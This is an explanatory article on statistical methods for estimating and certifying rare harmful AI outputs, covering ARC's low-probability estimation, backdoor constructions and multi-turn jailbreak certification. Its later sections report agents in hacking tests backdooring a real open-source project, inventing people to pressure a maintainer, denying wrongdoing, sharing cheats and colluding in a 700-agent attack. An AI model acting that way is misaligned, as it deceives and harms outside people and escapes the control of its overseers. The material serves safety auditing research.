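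The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate such probabilities even when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Let D be a distribution over inputs, M(x) the model's output for input x, and C a rule that gives 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

p = P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D,

when p is too small for sampling. The tests so far cover language models with at most four layers and networks with random weights.

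### Why estimate what no sample contains

ARC's 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project description and must never suggest one that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The post assumes that a detector has a reasonable chance of recognising such actions but takes too many resources to run on every suggestion after deployment. Developers could use adversarial training, which means searching for descriptions that set off the detector and training the assistant on them. But if only one description in a trillion sets it off, they may never find an example.

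The post proposes looking for structure inside the model instead. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the internal feature behind each respect is active on one input in 100. The probability of a flagged action is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if all 20 are always active together. The estimate depends almost entirely on how well the estimator accounts for the connections between features.

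According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, estimating the probability of a rare bad output would help when a model handles far more inputs in deployment than in training, or when inputs that were rare in training become common, for example because attackers choose them. The estimates might also expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a training environment, but the auditor would need a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. Developers could also train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure, even without an example of the failure.

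One reader objected to the tail-risk post by comparing its plan with research on certified robustness, which proves limits on how far small changes to an input can move a network's output. Those limits are often very weak because the methods lose information about how a network's internal quantities depend on one another. The post's author replied that ARC wants a best guess, because provable limits widen too quickly from layer to layer, but conceded that it is hard to know whether such a guess is reasonable, especially after developers have trained a model to lower that guess.

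The same reader doubted that tracking the correlations between every pair of layers was feasible. The author hoped to track only those that training had selected and treat the rest as random, but agreed that the whole plan was not that likely to work. Another discussion raised the concern that if a model can learn to evade the detector, training it to lower the estimated rate of alarms may only make it evade the detector more often. The author accepted that the detector must be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. A catastrophe with probability 10^-3 would then set off the detector with probability 10^-9, which is too rare for sampling but possibly not for a better estimator.

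The post also shows how modelling one layer at a time can fail. Suppose a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that cannot model the function treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

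*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods on a test with known answers. The test uses language models with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or English words. The tokens in each input are independent of one another. A chosen target token stands in for a harmful output, and the quantity to estimate is how often the model ranks that token first.

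The reference probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. The tests used up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model about 65,536 times per estimate, which gives plain sampling only a 0.7% chance of finding a target with probability 10^-7.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) treats each token position separately and favours the tokens that, on average, most raise the target's logit. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

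The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often the target's logit would be the highest. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) records 65,536 of the activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, and combines every part with every remainder. The estimate is the share of these 4.3 billion artificial activations that would produce the target.

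QLD assumes the two parts are independent, and it saves samples only if both contribute to the rare event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent, normally distributed quantities. If the event requires their sum to be very large, QLD needs about p^(-1/2) samples, or 32,000 for p = 10^-9. If one quantity counts twice as much in the sum, it needs about p^(-5/9), or 100,000. If only one counts, it needs a billion, as many as plain sampling.

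Wu and Hilton measured errors with the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The loss is 0 for an exact estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two. On average, both searches beat QLD at every model size, and QLD beat the fitted normal distribution. The order was the same when they used the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q. By that measure, MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the best single guess applied to every target. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the one-layer model, and MHIS did better on the other two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

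QLD improved with more samples only up to a point and still did worse than the searches, so most of its remaining error came from the independence assumption.

A search cannot help if there is no feasible way to find the right input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, so a search would estimate the probability of that hash as 0, whereas treating the hash as random gives 2^-256. This is why ARC remains more interested in extrapolation, although it performed worse in these tests. ARC also acknowledges that the test is unrealistic, because a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, and the behaviour that worries people usually takes many tokens.

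### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried another method on the same models, input distributions and reference probabilities. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when s reaches 0. For a rising series of levels L1, L2, …, L9 with L9 = 0,

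P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2, given s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ L9, given s ≥ L8).

If each of the nine factors is 0.1, the product is 10^-9. Suppose the auditor starts with 2,000 activations and 200 of them reach the first level. The auditor discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the level. About 200 of these reach the second level, and so on. If the moved copies were as good as independent draws, nine stages of 2,000 would give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 20%. Plain sampling with the same total of 18,000 draws has a 1 in 56,000 chance of producing the event.

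Parulekar and Liu's program sets each level during the run so that about 40% of the activations reach it. A probability of 10^-9 then takes about 23 levels. Between levels, the program makes 900 small random moves to each copy. It moves activations instead of inputs because activations vary continuously, while text can change only by whole tokens. The program needs a model of how activations are distributed to determine which moves are plausible. Parulekar and Liu fit this model to 65,536 activations from real inputs.

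### Zero estimates and the cost of underestimating

A search that finds no suitable input returns an estimate of 0, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing every estimate q with aq^c + b before scoring it, where b turns zeros into small positive numbers. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss. Parulekar and Liu object that choosing these constants requires the true probabilities, which an auditor doesn't have.

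They score the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at 0. In its basic form it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = q,

where ε is a small positive number. If ε were 0, α = 2 would give the Itakura–Saito loss. For any fixed p, the loss is smallest when q = p. Raising α makes underestimates more expensive than overestimates. At α = 1.5 and with a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both cost about 3.0. At α = 2, they cost 6.7 and 1.4.

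The table gives average losses for the four-layer model.

| Method | Itakura–Saito loss, adjusted estimates | New loss at α = 1.5, raw estimates | New loss at α = 2, raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (search) | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS (search) | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The searches fall from first to last largely because some of their estimates are zero. At α = 2 and the value of ε used here, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 3,000 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 30 million if it is 10^-5. A few zeros can therefore dominate an average, and the size of the penalty depends on ε. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD program, so only its last two figures come from the corrected version.

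The ranking of QLD and multilevel splitting depends on α because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Suppose one method's estimates are always 20 times too high, while another's are exact for half of the targets and 20 times too low for the rest. Their average losses are 5.4 and 2.7 at α = 1.5, but 2.0 and 8.0 at α = 2. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while one who must investigate every alarm may not.

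The advantage of multilevel splitting at α = 1.5 is also less certain than it appears in the table. On the two-layer model, it was almost level with QLD, at 51 to 54. A target with probability 10^-9 should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently. It still did better on targets that appeared between 50 and 200 times, at all three model sizes.

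### Bias from the fitted activation model

Multilevel splitting estimates the target's probability under a distribution fitted to activations, and this estimate may differ from the target's probability under real inputs. Some activations the method reaches may not correspond to any input. The fitted distribution is a Student-t, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and it treats the rescaled coordinates of an activation as independent.

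Parulekar and Liu varied the tails of the distribution for 12 targets on the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs. With their usual setting, one of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. With heavier tails, none were that low, but half were with somewhat lighter tails, and 11 were with a normal distribution. The choice of tails made little difference for two other input distributions. Without reference probabilities, an auditor would not know which case applied.

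Running the program again doesn't reveal this bias. In tests with five runs per target, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, so five estimates can agree closely and all be far too low. Longer runs probably wouldn't help much, since the random moves already seemed to explore each level well. Each estimate also took 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD, even on these very small models.

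### Networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove that a calculation from a network's weights can beat sampling. They study multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. These networks alternate multiplication by a matrix of weights with a simple function applied to each number. Given the weights of one particular network, the algorithm approximates the means and covariances of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. It can also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from the normal.

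For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the layers. The proof covers average performance over random weights and assumes a polynomial activation function. In experiments at width 256 with a common non-polynomial activation function, sampling's mean squared error was about 1,000 times that of the best versions of the algorithm with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

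Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a network's internal value exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10^-6. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing 0 when the probability is below about 2 × 10^-4. The algorithm outperformed every other method they tried until the probability was close to 2 × 10^-8.

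These networks are very different from language models, which have trained weights, take text as input and usually have dozens of layers. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, training was slightly less efficient than with the ordinary method, possibly because the weights stopped being random as training went on. They expect an estimator for trained networks to need a record of the training, so that it can model the structure that training selected and treat only the rest as random.

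### Planted triggers

Someone may also deliberately build a model to give a bad output on rare inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can add a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. The customer cannot feasibly detect the backdoor by testing the classifier.

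Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a step that checks whether small details of the input encode a valid signature. If they do, the program gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. A tester who found an input on which the two programs differ would have forged a signature. If secure signatures exist, no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs will find such an input, except with negligible probability. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

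Suppose a random input contains a valid signature with probability 2^-256, or about 10^-77. After a billion clean tests, the auditor can correctly claim with 95% confidence that a random input triggers the backdoor with probability at most 3 × 10^-9. But the key holder can trigger it every time by imperceptibly changing almost any input. The auditor's bound holds only for inputs drawn from D, and the key holder draws from a distribution that makes triggering inputs about 10^77 times as likely. Even a perfect estimate of p would look reassuring, because p is only about 10^-77. ARC accepts a similar limitation for a deceptive model that waits for one particular input that auditors cannot construct.

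A person who reads the program might notice the signature check. The second construction is hidden even from people who can inspect all the weights and training data, but it covers only simple networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The company draws that layer's weights from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret pattern to an input changes the answer. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which is related to hard lattice problems. For another, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of high-dimensional random data. The theorems don't show that anyone can hide a trigger this well in the weights of a trained language model.

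They do show that weights can pass every efficient test of randomness and still contain a trigger, which is a problem for any estimator that treats unexplained weights as random. Wu and colleagues expect that when an adversary chooses the weights, an estimator would need to know how they were chosen. A customer who receives only the finished model cannot check this.

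## Conversations and agents whose failures are not independent

Most of the calculations so far treat outputs as independent draws. But each reply in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, and AI agents (language models that use tools to work through long tasks) can find and use what other agents leave behind. Even outputs that don't affect each other can fail together because they share a model, a prompt or a fault in the test. Bounds that need only the probability of each failure still hold. Limits computed from a sample need independent units, so the auditor has to find a unit larger than a single output.

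### Certifying conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that a conversation draws out dangerous information. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote less harmful questions about a related person or book, and the researchers kept 100. They built a graph of these questions, linking two if their semantic similarity score was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbours are related but not near-copies.

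A conversation consists of five different questions. It counts as catastrophic if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, decides that any of the five replies reveals what the goal asks for. Wang and colleagues sampled conversations in four ways:

- *Random node* picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to defeat safety training, before each one with probability 20%.
- *Graph path* follows links in the graph, so each question is related to the next.
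- *Graph path with a harmful target* does the same but ends on a question close to the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive with rejection* chooses each next question according to the model's last response. After an answer, it gives neighbours closer to the goal 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, it favours neighbours further away.

For each goal and sampling method, the study ran 50 conversations and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the goals for two of the methods.

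| Model | Weapons, random | Weapons, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
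| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |

Nova Premier's low figures come largely from built-in filters that often block unsafe content. It had no failures in 50 cybercrime conversations, which gives an upper limit of 7.1%, the lowest possible with that many conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

### Why the whole conversation is the unit

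Replies within a conversation influence one another. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a question on its own but answered it when it appeared among other questions. Earlier replies also helped the models infer what the user wanted.

Whole conversations are nevertheless independent, because each one starts with newly drawn questions and an empty context. This is true even of the adaptive method, whose choices depend only on replies in the same conversation. (A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would need a reset before each test.)

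Suppose all 250 replies in 50 conversations are harmless. An auditor who counts them as 250 independent trials gets an upper limit of 1.5% on the risk per reply. But if the replies in a conversation always fail together, the risk per reply could be almost 7.1%, and the test would still have a 2.5% chance of finding no failures. Counting the conversations as 50 trials gives an upper limit of 7.1%, which is also valid for a single reply because any conversation with a harmful reply counts as harmful.

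### What the certificate covers

The interval applies only to conversations drawn in the same way as those sampled. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the adaptive method gave much higher limits than random questions with jailbreaks, while for DeepSeek-R1 the random questions gave higher limits. On 30 goals about other illegal activities, gpt-oss-120b's upper limits ranged from 11% to 17% across the four methods, compared with 31% to 61% for cybercrime.

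Wang and colleagues stress that their bounds cover every possible sequence of questions, not just a fixed list as in a benchmark. With 100 questions there are about nine billion sequences of five, and the interval bounds the average risk over all of them, weighted by how often the sampler picks each. But that average can be low even if one sequence fails every time, and an attacker could reuse that sequence. The sampler also doesn't represent ordinary users, who mostly ask about other things. The adaptive method chooses questions based on what each model refuses, so different models get different questions.

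In 157 of 160 cybercrime tests, the certified lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single questions. Part of that gap arises because a conversation gives the attacker five chances instead of one. When Wang and colleagues compared the limit with fixed five-question conversations, it was more than five points higher in only 22 tests.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

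In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking tasks in simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

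Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5; the other was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the Clopper–Pearson intervals would be as follows.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
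| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The last row describes this particular mix of models, so it is not the rate of any one of them.

This calculation has to use the 10 runs rather than the 19 actions. AISI notes that the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), that agent continued for 34 hours. When a bystander warned that its code was malicious, it denied this, rewrote the code's history and vouched for itself from a second account. Those later actions happened only because the first had met resistance. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, nearly twice the share of runs in which anything went wrong.

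Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A number of runs also shared a cause, a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

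iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs separately hit on the same way of exposing their attack tools to the internet. The four agents may have had no contact, but they ran the same model on similar tasks, so their failures can still be correlated.

### From the test to deployment

The intervals would apply, at best, to a repeat of the same test. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside systems. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Nobody can calculate that likelihood from the 122 runs alone, because they did not use the settings or the mix of tasks found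 in deployment.

The difference between the two models is also uncertain. If they had the same failure rate and the runs were independent, there would be only a 1.7% chance of Mythos 5 producing at least nine of their ten bad runs. But The Hacker News points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. A faulty prompt or a reusable account that affected mostly Mythos 5 runs could explain some of the gap.

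Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure is the risk for runs that share this particular history, so it can be far higher than the risk for a fresh run. If 5% of fresh runs reached such a point, about 4% of all fresh runs would lead to an attack from there.

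Switching models may not remove the shared cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

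### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In another incident that July, agents communicated with one another on a much larger scale. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

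Seven hundred agents are 58% of those on the board, but only 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000. Neither figure measures the risk from an agent working alone. Many of the agents that found the board had unintentionally impossible tasks and went on to share ways of cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

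OpenAI's technical report describes other shared causes. The agents exchanged messages through a software service they could all access. The research model behind much of the activity was trained when agents could already communicate in a similar way. OpenAI also notes that the test lacked the safeguards of its public products.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% risk of joining an attack. The expected number who join is 12. If the agents are independent, the chance that 700 or more join is about 10^-1050. Markov's inequality, which does not assume independence, gives an upper bound of 12/700, or 1.7%, on that chance.

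A shared cause can reach that bound. Suppose that, with probability 12/700, something makes exactly 700 randomly chosen agents join, and that otherwise none do. Each agent's risk is then (12/700) × (700/1,200), which is still 1%. Testing one agent at a time would not distinguish this case from independence.

Information about pairs of agents gives bounds in between. If the failures of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the number that fail is

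1,200 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 1,199ρ),

and Cantelli's inequality turns this into a bound.

| What the auditor knows, besides the 1% risk | Bound on the chance that 700 or more join |
|---|---|
| All agents are independent | about 10^-1050 |
| No two agents' failures are correlated | 0.0025% |
| Every pair has correlation 0.01 | 0.033% |
| Every pair has correlation 0.1 | 0.30% |
| Nothing more | 1.7% |

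The first row is reassuring mostly because it assumes full independence, which is much stronger than a lack of correlation between pairs. An auditor would have to justify that assumption from the way the system keeps agents apart, and in July the agents got around that separation.

The bound from Markov's inequality holds only if the 1% is each agent's risk in the setting where the agents actually work. If agents have a 1% risk when tested in isolation but join an attack 50% of the time when they can read one another's messages, the expected number that join is 600 and the bound rises to 86%.

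### The union bound for long runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, each influenced by the last. Let p_i be the probability that step i fails. The *union bound* states that

P(at least one of N steps fails) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N,

however the steps depend on one another. It is Markov's inequality applied to the number of failed steps. The sum is the mean of that number, and the threshold is 1.

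When the risk is small, the union bound is only slightly stricter than assuming independence. To keep the chance of any failure to 1%, the union bound requires the step risks to add up to at most 1%, while independence would allow 1.005%. Dependence can also make the true chance much lower than the bound. If 1,000 steps each have a risk of 10^-5, the bound is 1%, but if they all fail together, the chance of any failure is only 10^-5. The expected number of failures is 0.01 whether the steps fail together or separately, because failing together is rarer but produces 1,000 failures at once.

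The p_i are hard to estimate. Suppose an auditor tests single steps from a fresh start and measures a risk of 10^-6 per step. The union bound for a 500-step run is then 0.05%. But an agent that has been failing at its task for a while may behave differently, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards more transgressive solutions. If the risk is 10^-6 for each of the first 100 steps and 10^-3 for each of the next 400, the union bound is about 40%. The auditor therefore has to sample late steps from real long runs, or test complete runs and count each as one trial.

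The union bound also applies to the errors of an audit. Wang and colleagues computed 272 intervals for each model, one for each of 68 goals and four sampling methods. At 95% confidence, as many as 14 of the 272 could be expected to miss the true value. By the union bound, an error rate of 0.018% per interval is enough to give 95% confidence that all 272 hold. At that rate, the upper limit of an interval based on 50 clean conversations rises from 7.1% to 17%.

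### Effective sample size under correlation

Hoeffding's inequality can fail completely when outputs share a cause. If a single coin flip decides whether all n outputs are harmful or all are harmless, the average harm score is 0 or 1 however large n is. (The inequality does survive some dependence. It holds if the expected score of each output, given all the earlier scores, is always μ.)

For less extreme cases, suppose an auditor makes n runs in groups of m, such as m runs in each test environment. Failures in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. Each run then adds its covariance with m − 1 others to the variance of the measured failure rate, which multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance:

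n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If AISI's 122 runs were pairs that always failed or succeeded together, the effective sample size would be 61. Ten bad runs in 122 would then count as five in 61, and the interval would widen from 4.0%–14.6% to 2.7%–18.1%.

With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 runs in 20 environments are equivalent to 169 independent runs. Adding more runs in the same 20 environments cannot raise this above 20/0.1 = 200. In a single environment, the limit is 10.

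The formula helps little after a clean test, because data without failures contain no information about ρ. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 harmless outputs, 1,000 in each of ten environments. If all the outputs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.03%. If the outputs in each environment are always either all harmful or all harmless, the test amounts to only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so the auditor has to choose between them on other grounds or use the higher limit.

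### Varying prompts, tasks and environments

More environments give more information per run, but each one takes work to build. If setting up an environment costs as much as c runs, the number of runs in each that gives the largest effective sample size for a fixed budget is

m = √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ ).

For c = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the optimal number of runs per environment is about 13. A budget equivalent to 1,000 runs then covers about 30 environments and gives an effective sample size of 179. The effective sample size would be 121 with 50 runs per environment and 48 with one.

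If an auditor varies only the prompts, a fault in the environment can still affect every run, as can a badly worded prompt if only the environments vary. The auditor should therefore draw prompts, tasks and environments at random from lists that resemble the intended use. The same applies to the conversations that Wang and colleagues sampled, 50 on each of 40 cybercrime goals. These conversations support a claim about those goals, but a claim about cybercrime in general rests on a sample of only 40 goals.

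The auditor can find out which shared causes matter by changing them deliberately. Half the runs could use a task with a permitted solution and half an impossible version of it. Each version would be run both with and without contact between agents, with all the runs in random order. Runs meant to be independent also need new accounts, and the auditor needs to search for anything that earlier agents left outside the test machine. For example, wiping AISI's machines would not have removed the messages on a public website.

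When agents will work together, the auditor has to test them together and count each group as one trial. The Hugging Face incident therefore counts as one failure, not 700. It also can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur, because METR chose to investigate it because it had gone wrong. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of groups would mount such an attack, the auditor has to test 59 separate groups and see no attacks. At 1,200 agents per group, that takes about 71,000 agents.
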